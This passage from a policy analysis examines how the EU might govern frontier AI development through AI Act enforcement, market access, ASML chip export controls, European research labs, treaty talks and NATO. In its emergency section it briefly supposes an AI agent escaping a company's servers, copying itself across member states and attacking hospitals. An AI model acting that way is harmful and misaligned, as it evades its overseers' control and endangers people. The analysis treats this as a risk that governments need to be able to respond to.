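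The delays rarely kept Europeans from the best model. The one exception was Claude 3 Opus, whose web app reached the EU 71 days late while the model ranked highest. European developers could still build on the model from the same day as Americans. Delays also became less common, and the four companies withheld no public release from the EU in the first five months of 2026.

Three newer consumer products (Apple's new Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots) had launched in the United States by October 2026 but largely not in the EU, according to Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026). Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, told the programme that the EU's strict technology laws were the reason. Apple had earlier kept its Apple Intelligence features out of Europe and blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition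 law for the largest platforms, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis. Companies have an interest in blaming regulators for a late product, but the delays are too regular for that to be the whole explanation.

When a company delays a European launch, European users wait and the company's research continues as before. A developer could also avoid the rules by keeping its best model in-house and selling Europeans an older one, because the AI Act may not cover a model that a company never sells. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest for the most capable in-house models, which are the kind most likely to lead to superintelligence.

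Chinese developers have so far taken less notice of EU rules. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, found the training-data summary that the Act requires from only one Chinese company, MiniMax. The Commission has since included Chinese companies in its formal requests. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that officials were reviewing the replies, but outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese developers answered. A company that earns most of its money in China and publishes its weights for free has little European revenue to lose.

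### What a fine would cost

The AI Act's fines are small relative to frontier developers' revenue. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. At that rate, its annual revenue would be $68 billion, and the maximum fine of 3% would be about $2 billion, or eleven days' revenue.

The actual maximum would currently be lower, because the Act bases it on turnover in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If its revenue had been that high in every quarter of 2025, the Commission could fine it at most about $170 million in 2026. A company whose revenue grows twelvefold in a year can afford far more than the maximum fine.

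The same filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A $2 billion fine is less than 0.25% of that. Anthropic's managers and investors would notice such a fine, since it is more than three times the company's $567 million operating loss for the quarter, but they would have little need to change the company's plans.

Nobody knows what reaching superintelligence first would be worth to a company. If its managers put the value at $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration, a rule that lowered their chance of being first by 0.2 percentage points would cost them an expected $2 billion, as much as the fine. If the Commission wanted a three-month pause in training, the managers might easily expect to lose more than that by obeying, which would give them a financial reason to pay the fine and keep training.

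### What losing the EU market would cost

The Commission's power to take a model off the European market is a stronger threat. The EU accounts for roughly 16% of world output. If it also accounted for 16% of Anthropic's revenue, leaving would cost the company about $11 billion a year at current revenue, more than five times the maximum fine. Managers who valued the prize at $1 trillion could justify that loss only if they believed each year outside the EU raised their chance of winning by about one percentage point.

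The loss in profit would be smaller than the loss in revenue, because serving customers takes chips. Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss, which suggests that it had more demand than its computing power could meet. A company in that position could use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere or to train its next model. But its European customers would go to competitors, and some would not come back. Investors who had lent money expecting global growth might also become less willing to lend.

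These rough figures give an idea of what the EU can ask for. Outside testing, better security and prompt incident reports cost a developer far less than leaving the market, so a company that wants European customers should usually accept them. But it might refuse to give up the lead in a race for superintelligence, because if it thought it was a year from winning, it could leave the EU and expect to return later on its own terms.

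Developers can also comply slowly. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September that the EU had obtained the access it had been seeking. Market power probably helped the Commission get it, but a delay of several months is long when developers often replace their best models within a year.

### The record of enforcement

The EU has been fining large technology companies for years. In 2023 Ireland's data protection regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was fined €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025. These figures come from *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), an article on the conservative American site RedState that presents the fines as an attack on American business. It also lists €1.59 billion in fines under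 the Digital Markets Act since April 2025: €890 million for Google, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta.

Data protection enforcement has been slow despite the large fines. National authorities in 27 countries share the work, and Christoph notes that critics accuse some of them of providing too few resources and applying the law inconsistently. Ireland has had an especially heavy workload because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there. The AI Act avoids this problem for frontier models because the Commission itself enforces the rules for them.

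The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, so that law's record is a better guide to what AI developers can expect. By early December 2026 it had reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report. It fined AliExpress €550 million, Temu €200 million and X €120 million. Two of the three are Chinese online shops, which suggests that the EU can also penalise Chinese companies when they have many European customers. The Commission tells critics who find it hesitant that its decisions have to survive in court and that it cares more about better services than about fines.

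A recent case against Meta supports that answer. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of turnover, which for Meta would be more than €12 billion. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*, Meta promised at the end of November 2026 to let users file a report in two clicks instead of the 11 to 20 needed before, and the Commission agreed to close the case once the change was in place. The threat of a fine was enough to change the product, though only after a year or more.

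Other cases take longer. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of doing too little against fraudulent advertisements, in an investigation it opened in April 2024. After more than two and a half years, this was still a preliminary finding, and Meta had months to reply. That pace is tolerable for advertisements because the harm is spread over many small frauds and a late remedy still prevents future ones. If people lost control of an AI system, a late remedy might be useless.

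Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice and has so far faced no public penalty. Christoph argues that other companies would have a reason to sign if officials visibly demanded more information from non-signatories than from signatories. The public cannot yet see whether officials do this.

The EU has also used its Digital Omnibus to postpone rules on high-risk uses of AI that were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500 reports that lawmakers said the delay was needed because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were late. Lawmakers chose fixed dates, so companies cannot count on a further delay if the standards are late again.

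The postponement's relevance to frontier AI is debatable. It left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, and the same amendments added new bans, so a developer would be unwise to assume the EU is retreating from regulation in general. But it shows that the EU passed demanding rules before it had the means to apply them, and that industry can hope for more time when that happens.

### American pressure on EU rules

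The US government treats many of the EU's digital fines as a trade barrier. On 24 July 2026, after the latest fines on Google, President Donald Trump accused the EU of robbing American companies and taxpayers and said the United States would investigate, CBS News reported in *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*. He meant an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows the government to impose tariffs over unfair foreign practices. According to RedState, he threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed the penalties.

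The investigation had apparently not begun four months later, because on 28 November Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, was still urging Trump to open it formally. The Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress, but Trump would not need Congress for an investigation or for the tariffs that might follow. Lobbyists are also pressing him. In October a Washington group called Public Policy Solutions began a campaign for the investigation and for a review of European companies' federal contracts.

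The latest dispute is over a digital services tax proposed by António Costa, the president of the European Council. The State Department warned the EU against it in late November. The tax would apply to companies with more than €750 million in annual revenue worldwide and at least €50 million in Europe. All member states would have to agree, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands were reluctant, according to TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech*. European politicians have sometimes strengthened the American case. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, called a fine of about $5 billion on Google "a new revenue stream", according to Townhall.

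American threats have not stopped the EU from enforcing its digital laws. The Commission sent its first binding questions to AI developers a month after Trump's threat and charged Meta in December. Threats may still deter officials from taking other actions, but that is much harder to observe. A large fine on Anthropic or OpenAI would be a better test, since retaliatory tariffs could cost European exporters far more than the fine would raise.

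The US government can also withhold the models themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of American export controls. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) described the European reaction as a "wake-up call". Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, wrote to the Commission that Washington had cut off the single market overnight, and suggested inviting Anthropic to move its headquarters to the EU. The Decoder considered the idea unrealistic. GovAI now thinks that American national security concerns may limit European access more than regulation does.

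The Brussels effect depends on companies being free to sell in Europe and wanting to. If the US government decides who may buy the best models, the Commission's threat to keep them off the EU market is much weaker, because the companies might not be allowed to sell them there anyway.

### ASML's chipmaking machines

The EU also has leverage over the supply of chips through the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Chipmakers use lithography machines to print circuits onto silicon, and the Taiwanese company TSMC needs EUV machines to make the most advanced AI chips. Without new machines and spare parts from ASML, the world could not keep adding AI compute at anything like its present rate.

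The Dutch government decides where ASML may export. EU law has a common list of sensitive goods, but each member state grants or refuses its own export licences, so the Commission cannot order ASML to stop selling to anyone. The United States also has a good deal of influence. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked what would have been ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

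Members of both parties in Congress now want to go further. The MATCH Act, which they introduced in April 2026, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers 150 days to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. If they did not, the US Commerce Department could extend its jurisdiction to foreign machines that contain American technology. The bill would also end servicing of machines already in China. In November the Dutch government formally rejected the proposal, citing sovereignty and the economic risks for ASML, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported.

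Because of the EUV ban, Chinese chipmakers bought older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead, spending more than $13 billion on them between 2024 and early 2026. They now have an estimated 300 or more in operation. Their engineers can make advanced chips on these machines, including Huawei's Ascend AI chips, by exposing each silicon wafer several times, though this process costs more and yields fewer working chips. The ban has therefore probably helped to keep China short of AI compute, but it has not kept Chinese companies from training capable models.

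Ending maintenance would have a quicker effect than refusing new sales, because machines in use need spare parts and software updates. But critics of the MATCH Act warn that Chinese chipmakers could take their machines apart, copy them and keep them running. ASML could lose up to $9 billion in Chinese sales, and China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical raw materials. Chinese decrees adopted in 2026 also provide for heavy penalties on foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

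To slow American developers, the Dutch government would have to stop ASML from supplying or servicing machines for TSMC and the other companies that make chips for them. Existing chips would keep working, so a developer already close to superintelligence could still build it with the chips it had. The cutoff would hurt every buyer of advanced chips, including those in Europe. The United States could respond with tariffs, with controls on the American parts in ASML's machines, or by withdrawing military support from Europe. ASML would be more useful in an agreement that the United States supported, in which the Netherlands could promise to let it supply only chipmakers whose customers accepted inspection.

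### Does the EU matter if superintelligence is close?

People who worry about advanced AI have disagreed for years over whether European policy is worth their time. A debate that began online in early 2022 is still useful because it set out most of the main arguments before the AI Act existed. It was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

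The EU's defenders relied first on the Brussels effect, which they expected to spread good rules well beyond Europe. They also argued that ideas from Brussels could spread through standards and trade agreements, even where companies had no commercial reason to adopt them. The EU or its members belong to the G7, the G20 and NATO, work with the United States on technology standards, and at that time had better relations with China than Washington did. The defenders added that a bloc behind in AI has less to lose from caution than the leaders do, and that legal definitions written early can shape an industry for decades.

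Their opponents replied that the EU had few serious AGI projects and no military research agencies like those of the United States. If armed forces or intelligence services led AGI development, European product law would be irrelevant. Some also feared that EU rules would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, because the Americans earned more in Europe. That would be a bad result for anyone who thought AGI would be easy to control and preferred that Americans build it first.

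The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a broader objection, based on two views of international politics. Liberalism holds that institutions and trade shape what states do, while realism holds that states compete for power and obey rules only when it suits them. The EU matters a good deal in the liberal view and much less in the realist one. Ngo thought realism better described how states would behave if AGI became frightening and threatened to shift the balance of power. He also expected that governments would have to act fast, and he could imagine the United States doing so far more easily than the EU. He thought Europe could still matter, since a leading AI company might yet appear there and ASML gave it a place in the chip supply chain.

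One reply was that Ngo had described how a catastrophe might happen, whereas people who want to prevent one have a reason to strengthen cooperation. The defender who had started the debate argued that realism is roughly how governments think when they distrust each other. On this view, distrust would weaken the Brussels effect and the partnerships, but the degree of distrust can change, and governments could achieve with trust anything they can achieve without it. That is a fair answer to the idea that rivalry makes rules pointless, but it does not explain how the EU could create trust between Washington and Beijing, and in a crisis there may be no time to build any.

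Events have since given both sides some support. While the Code of Practice was being drafted, a European sceptic predicted that strict rules would drive frontier companies out of the EU or lead them to withhold their latest models. Most of the leading American companies instead signed the Code and stayed, although several of their products have arrived late. Ngo's view better fits what happened with Fable 5. When American officials became worried about it, Europeans lost access within days of its launch, despite the size of the EU market and the EU's partnership with the United States.

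The EU's defender conceded that Washington would have a clear advantage if governments had only three to six months to act. The EU has no equivalent of an American executive order, and its common budget was only about 1.5% of the bloc's output, compared with about 20% for the US federal government. He thought the EU could do better on slower problems, because it passed technology laws regularly while Congress was deadlocked. He hoped that an agency with long experience of inspecting AI companies would already be in place when a crisis came. He imagined one with more than twenty years of practice, whereas the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months.

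## Could the EU build frontier AI or broker an international agreement?

The EU has little power over research that companies keep in-house in the United States or China. European governments are therefore trying to develop more advanced AI of their own, and several ministers want the EU to seek a global safety agreement. By early December 2026, the governments had announced large investment plans but finalized few of them, and the ministers were still calling for treaty talks to begin.

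### Would a European frontier model bring influence?

In a letter before a leaders' meeting in November, Finland and Estonia called for investment in European frontier models, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They described this investment as an economic priority and the foundation of Europe's influence over the future of AI. They thought Europe could still compete at the frontier if it raised enough capital and added computing power.

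A government with a leading AI developer at home can more easily learn what AI advances are coming. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Europe study, found that European policymakers often have to rely on outside sources and so have trouble checking technical claims. A government with a leading developer could also offer to restrain it in return for restraint elsewhere, and would be less exposed to foreign export controls like those that cut off Europeans' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

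But a European developer near the frontier would give American and Chinese companies another rival in a dangerous race. Thieves would also have another set of model weights to steal, and a treaty would have to bind another party with a lot to lose. A developer that stayed a year behind would add less to these risks, but it would also give the EU little to bargain with.

The EU may be able to get some of the same influence more cheaply. Britain's AI Security Institute gained access to leading models by hiring good testers, without training a frontier model. The Greek news site Newsit (2026) reported that on 1 December Dimitris Papastergiou, Greece's minister for digital governance, similarly proposed that the EU's AI Office check models' safeguards independently. It would use the computing power of the EU's "AI factories", supercomputing centres that serve researchers and startups. That would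 cost far less than developing a frontier model and would not add a competitor.

However, evaluating AI requires some of the same skills as developing it. In *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means for Europe's Tech* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026), Nicole Lemke of the think tank interface said that Europe does not have to win the race for scale but needs enough technical depth in models and hardware. She warned that frontier expertise, including the ability to evaluate AI, builds on itself.

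European leaders have not agreed on how far to pursue frontier AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in September 2026 that Europe did not need to develop the frontier technology to get the most value from it. In early December the French president, Emmanuel Macron, told a conference in Paris that Europe could win the AI race and wanted to, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026).

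### What the experts recommend

Besides enforcing the AI Act, the AI Office works on getting more frontier AI developed in Europe. In April 2026 it brought together more than 100 experts, including people from nine European developers, and on 15 July it published their advice as *Enhancing competitiveness, sovereignty and security of the European Union in frontier AI*. The advice does not bind the Commission. Agenda Digitale (2026) points out that the office was about to gain its powers to fine developers. The office wants Mistral to succeed, but it also has to decide how strictly to apply the law to the company.

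The experts thought the next one or two years would probably be decisive for Europe. They said AI might match or exceed people at all cognitive tasks within a decade, or sooner. They also noted that leading developers increasingly use their best models to automate work on the next generation before releasing those models publicly. Several saw this as a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human help. The experts worried that public authorities did not fully know what such models could already do.

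Europe is far behind in frontier AI. Its frontier developers together earn about 1% as much as their foreign competitors. The EU produces about 15% of world output but hosts only 5% of AI computing capacity, and the experts suggested raising its share of capacity to match its share of output by 2030. They estimated that global capacity doubles about every seven months. At that rate, the EU would have to more than triple its capacity every year just to keep its 5% share.

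The Commission aims to triple computing capacity in the EU through its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, Margarida Silva of the research group SOMO told Soares and Jahangir. At the growth rate the experts give, computing capacity in the rest of the world would triple in eleven months.

The EU faces other obstacles besides funding. Industrial electricity there cost more than twice as much as in the United States in 2025, and about 50% more than in China. The experts proposed special zones with a single permitting authority, for example at former coal plants that already have a grid connection. They also wanted an EU-wide technology visa, more capital for growing companies, and exemptions from data protection law for training models. The exemptions might also bring American products to Europe sooner, since data protection law was the main regulatory cause of late launches.

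Their research proposals include open projects that reproduce the leading companies' methods. These projects would help European researchers understand frontier AI better and reduce dependence on a few firms, but they would also help people who wanted to misuse the methods.

Negele and colleagues were more cautious about where to put the money, warning that premature investment could be very costly. They still thought artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. They found European models six to twelve months behind American and Chinese ones, and European AI policy scattered across Commission departments and member states. They mainly recommended that von der Leyen commission a preparedness plan, within months, from someone with the standing of Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on competitiveness shaped much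 of the Commission's agenda. The plan would determine what Europe can buy from partners and what it must control itself.

A group of independent experts has since partly answered this question in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written between May and September. They argue that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI. They consider both foreign and European models, but focus on foreign ones because a successful European project would cost so much.

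Relying on foreign models is more realistic at present, but it makes governance harder. The American government would have to back any guarantee of access, since it can override a company's promise with an export control. If the EU depended on that guarantee, the Commission would have more reason to hesitate before fining an American developer or ordering its model off the market.

### What the money would buy

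The EU's largest project is a set of seven "AI gigafactories", data centres big enough to train advanced models. Von der Leyen said in November that about €30 billion was being raised for them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The largest cloud companies were expected to invest $527 billion in 2026. At that rate, they would spend €30 billion in a little over three weeks.

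The gigafactories are also late. Companies and governments in 16 member states had expressed interest in projects worth more than €230 billion, but firm commitments have been harder to get. The organisers moved the deadline for bids from November to February, and in late October they extended it again so that member states could finish their budgets and commit funds, according to the Armenian news site Mitk (2026).

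Von der Leyen estimated that "tech sovereignty" would cost at least €500 billion. Report.az's *Costa* (2026) lists chip manufacturing, computing capacity and advanced models among what this would cover. The €500 billion would be spread over several years, but it is close to what the cloud companies were expected to invest in one year. No one has yet said where most of the money would come from.

On 25 November Virkkunen announced the Sovereign Tech Equity Fund, which might supply some of it. The fund would buy stakes in AI, quantum computing and other technology companies, with a target size of €50 billion, as WAM's *EU plans €50 billion investment in AI, quantum computing* (2026) reported. The Commission hopes each euro of EU money will attract up to six more from other investors, according to Mediafax's *Europa versus SUA și China*. At that ratio, the EU would put in only about €7 billion.

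The fund does not exist yet. The Commission has proposed a law that would let it create the fund, but the proposal has no fixed budget and still needs approval from the European Parliament and the Council of national ministers. CryptoPotato's *EU Targets €50B Fund for AI and Quantum to Close Gap* gives 2028 as the planned start. That is late by the experts' estimate and by that of an EU envoy, who said in Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up.

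### A CERN for AI

Some Europeans would rather pool research in one public laboratory. Their model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund together because none could easily afford its machines alone. Von der Leyen made the same comparison in 2024, when she promised a European AI research council that would pool resources.

The nearest thing so far to an EU effort to build frontier AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), called it historic. The seven countries plan a non-profit laboratory with more than €1 billion in resources for its first phase. The laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team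 up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

Private partners have promised €800 million of that over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. That is €160 million a year, roughly Anthropic's revenue for one day. Part of it will be computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The laboratory is meant to make Europe more independent, but one of its founding partners is an American supplier, the chip designer AMD.

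The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night. If those chips were all in one place and performed as well as the chips in the earlier example, they could train a model that reaches the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk in less than a month. But leading developers passed that threshold in about 2023, and the computing power used in frontier training is growing four- to fivefold a year, according to the experts' report. The governments have not said which machines they would provide, or whether researchers could use enough of them together for a large experiment.

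EFAI's founders want to study models of the physical world, new training methods, simulation and tools for science. They do not seem to intend it to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI on general-purpose models. This makes it less likely to worsen the race, at least until one of its new methods works, but it also gives the EU little say over the systems that American and Chinese companies are building now. The founders favour open science but have not settled the terms on which the laboratory would release its models or their weights. They should do so before it has a result that would be dangerous to publish.

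### Calls for a slowdown and a treaty

Von der Leyen called for slower development of frontier AI in her annual address to the European Parliament on 16 September 2026. She was most worried about hacking and about models that help build more capable versions of themselves. She said that the chief executives of the most advanced companies had told the EU it was "time to slow down", and that governments should be just as clear. A week earlier Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on companies to advance their models more slowly, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI.

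Von der Leyen's practical proposals were modest. She said she would invite the main frontier developers to discuss how the EU could support their own efforts to slow down. She also promised to work with Canada, Britain and other partners on testing models, verification, early warning and security, according to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). With Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, in the chamber as her guest, she proposed widening the EU's trade agreement with Canada to cover AI.

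The EU could find it useful to work with Canada and Britain even without a treaty. Countries that want to limit AI first have to agree on how to measure it, and Britain's testers could help with that. Google DeepMind is also headquartered in Britain, which gives Britain some legal authority over part of a leading developer. But the three partners together could not compel a company in California to change what it does internally.

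Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, welcomed the directness of the speech but told Soares and Jahangir that it lacked clear red lines, independent evaluation of the strongest systems, and a plan for what to do if nobody can show that a system is under human control. Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked that the speech repeated Amodei's language almost word for word. Her complaint has some force, because an EU that only supports whatever slowdown the companies choose leaves them to set the limit.

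Hungary went further in an informal discussion paper in October. It proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would work inside the companies while they develop and test models. The experts would assess the risks and could slow or stop work on a model they judged too dangerous, as the Hungarian news site 444 reported. They would have to pass security checks. Hungary also wanted a network of national contact points for cases where a company loses control of a model.

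This proposal is important because it includes the power to stop development. According to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026), Virkkunen said on 1 December that existing law bars developers from continuing to develop, sell or use a model if its systemic risk is unacceptable. But the company makes the first judgement of what is acceptable. Hungary would give that judgement to people who do not work for the company and have no financial interest in continuing development.

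The EU would have difficulty getting the team into laboratories outside Europe. It could require access to a laboratory in Paris, but a laboratory in San Francisco would have to agree, or the United States would have to let European officials halt an American company's research. The United States seems very unlikely to allow that without a treaty that gave Americans similar rights elsewhere. The EU could make access a condition of selling in Europe, though a company close to superintelligence might prefer to leave the European market. In November, six member states, including Hungary, still had not chosen a national authority to enforce the AI Act, more than a year after the deadline, according to Mitk. Ten others had made only a provisional choice.

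The leaders of all 27 member states discussed AI in depth for the first time in Dublin on 13 November. They heard from Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, who wanted faster decisions and more money, and from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about the dangers of AI. António Costa, who chaired the meeting, said afterwards that the EU could use its experience with the AI Act to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026).

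The European Council's *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) lists the Dublin meeting as informal, a format leaders use for discussion rather than formal decisions. The leaders in Dublin agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027. They did not adopt Hungary's proposed team, give anyone a mandate to negotiate a treaty, or commit new money.

Ministers discussed the subject again in Brussels on 1 December, after Amodei had published another essay calling for a slowdown and Anthropic had disclosed new AI-generated attacks on encryption. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, said the EU should speak with one voice and promote an international agreement. His French colleague, Anne Le Hénanff, wanted Europe to play an important part in creating a framework, and rejected the idea that AI safety was a matter only for the regions that build AI. Estonia's minister, Liisa Pakosta,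 called for a "global understanding" on risks such as autonomous weapons, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*.

Other ministers had different priorities. UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact* reported that Poland's Dariusz Standerski wanted more investment and automated defences against cyberattacks, while Germany's Karsten Wildberger stressed that Europe had to catch up in advanced models. The ministers reached a common position that day on mobile satellite services, for which they had a draft law, but on a global AI agreement they had only one another's statements to consider. A formal proposal from the Commission to open negotiations would be the best sign that the calls for an agreement had had an effect.

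### How the EU would have to decide

The EU can act only where its member states have given it power, and they have given it a good deal of power over civilian AI. A qualified majority of the Council (at least 55% of member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population) could probably authorise the Commission to negotiate a treaty on the safety testing of commercial models. The European Parliament would then have to consent to the treaty.

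The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a precedent for an international agreement. The Commission signed it on behalf of the EU in September 2024, alongside the United States and Britain. But the convention leaves out national defence and lets governments exempt national security, the areas where rival powers would most want to check on each other.

EU foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity, so one government can block a common position or sanctions. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member state. Each member state would therefore have to join and ratify, in its own right, any agreement that covered military AI or let foreign inspectors into secret facilities. The EU's trade agreement with Canada also needed ratification by every member state. In 2016 the regional parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium, held up the signing, and nine years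 later several countries had still not ratified the agreement.

The EU is also slow to agree on spending. All member states have to approve its seven-year budget, and on 26 November their leaders failed to agree on the one for 2028 to 2034. Costa had proposed €1,582 billion, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). That is about €226 billion a year, roughly half the capital spending expected of the largest cloud companies in 2026. It would have to fund everything the EU does, with 42% going to farming and support for poorer regions.

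The budget would also leave little money for unexpected needs. In October von der Leyen compared an earlier draft to a straitjacket because it fixed 99.5% of spending in advance, as Infostart's *Kényszerzubbonyt emlegetett Von der Leyen* (2026) reported. Half a percent of €1,582 billion is about €8 billion over seven years, which would also have to cover wars, floods and financial crises.

### What would happen in an emergency

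If an AI agent escaped from a company's servers, copied itself onto computers in several member states and began attacking hospitals, the Commission could use its AI Act powers without a vote by the 27 governments. But even an order to withdraw the model would not remove the copies already running.

National authorities would have to do that. The EU has networks through which national cybersecurity agencies share warnings, but each country controls its own police, intelligence services and armed forces. One government might want to disconnect a large data centre at once, while another might worry about the businesses that used it. If the company's home government refused to help, the EU could impose sanctions only if all member states agreed. Finland and Estonia asked in November for EU-level measures for serious AI incidents, and Hungary's proposed contact points would help with the first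 few hours. Both proposals would be sensible places to start because they are cheap and need no foreign government's consent.

The EU can reach unanimity quickly. In February 2022 it froze the Russian central bank's reserves within days of the invasion of Ukraine, because the threat was plain and governments broadly agreed on what to do. An AI emergency might be much less clear at first, and engineers might disagree about what the system was doing and whether it could spread. EU leaders can be very slow when they disagree. At their October summit they took about 15 hours to finish the first day's conclusions, mostly because of a few paragraphs on energy and emissions trading, according to Proto Thema's *Διχασμένοι οι «27» για ενέργεια, προϋπολογισμό και Ουκρανία*.

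### What European governments want

The EU's wish to catch up weakens its case for a slowdown. If European leaders ask American companies to slow down while announcing that Europe will win the race, others may suspect that they mainly want time. This is because a pause would help any country that is behind, whatever its motives. The EU could answer that suspicion by accepting the same limits for Mistral and its own public laboratories from the start.

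The effort to catch up also competes with safety for political attention. The Swedish and Belgian prime ministers have asked to delay or review parts of the EU's AI rules, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, won exemptions for industrial uses, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Elszabadult MI-modell és titkos kínai paktumok kényszeríthetik térdre az EU-t* (2026). But the two aims need not conflict. In Finland, 66% of companies used AI in 2025, the highest share in the EU, and Finland is also one of the two countries that asked for an incident plan.

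Dependence on American suppliers makes governments more careful about offending Washington. A note prepared for the Dublin meeting found that Europe relies on foreign companies for computing power, advanced models, chips, cloud services and AI software. It added that foreign investors often step in when European ones cannot finance large and risky projects. Von der Leyen still supported a slowdown, which put her at odds with Donald Trump, who had dismissed the alarm over AI safety (Business Standard, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). But criticising American policy in a speech is much less risky than acting against an American supplier.

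Public opinion favours caution. In a Eurobarometer survey published in 2025, 84% of respondents said that AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This is a much weaker demand than a treaty on superintelligence, and few voters are likely to choose a government on that issue. But politicians believe they need public trust. Papastergiou argued that Europe will make full use of AI only if citizens are convinced that governments can control it, and that companies should not decide how much risk a society bears. Another serious incident could turn the public's general unease into pressure for a specific law.

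The EU's trade disputes with both Washington and Beijing also make it a weaker broker between them. Trump has threatened tariffs over the EU's digital fines. Von der Leyen put the EU's trade deficit with China at €1 billion a day in 2025 and called the imbalance unsustainable. The Commission is preparing new defences against it. Washington and Beijing also already talk to each other directly about AI. The EU could still help by drafting technical rules with Canada and Britain, testing them on its own developers, and offering them to both governments. It could also make ASML's machines part of a deal, if the Dutch government agreed.

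## What could NATO do about advanced AI?

NATO deals with military AI, which the EU's AI Act excludes, but NATO has no authority over companies. It has so far worked mainly on using AI in its forces and headquarters, and it has no public policy on superintelligence.

### What the treaty allows

Under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, the members consult whenever one of them thinks a member's territory, political independence or security is under threat. Poland asked for such talks in September 2025, after Russian drones entered its airspace. A member government that feared a foreign AI project, or an AI system spreading out of control, could also request talks without any change to the treaty, though the talks would not oblige anyone to act.

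Under Article 5, an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each ally must then help, but it decides how and need not use armed force. The allies have invoked the article once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In 2014 they agreed that a cyberattack could also be serious enough to trigger it, so an enemy that used AI to shut down a member's power grid might face a joint response. The article is of little use against an AI accident, because there might be no enemy to deter or fight.

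NATO decides by consensus, without a vote, so a proposal passes only if no member government objects. At a press conference on 2 December 2026, a journalist asked Mark Rutte, the Secretary General, whether the allies agreed that Poland could shoot down missiles heading towards it while they were over Ukraine. Rutte said there was no consensus, and he did not answer when pressed on whether Poland needed NATO's approval, according to Habertürk's *NATO Genel Sekreteri Rutte 3. Dünya Savaşı ihtimalini değerlendirdi*.

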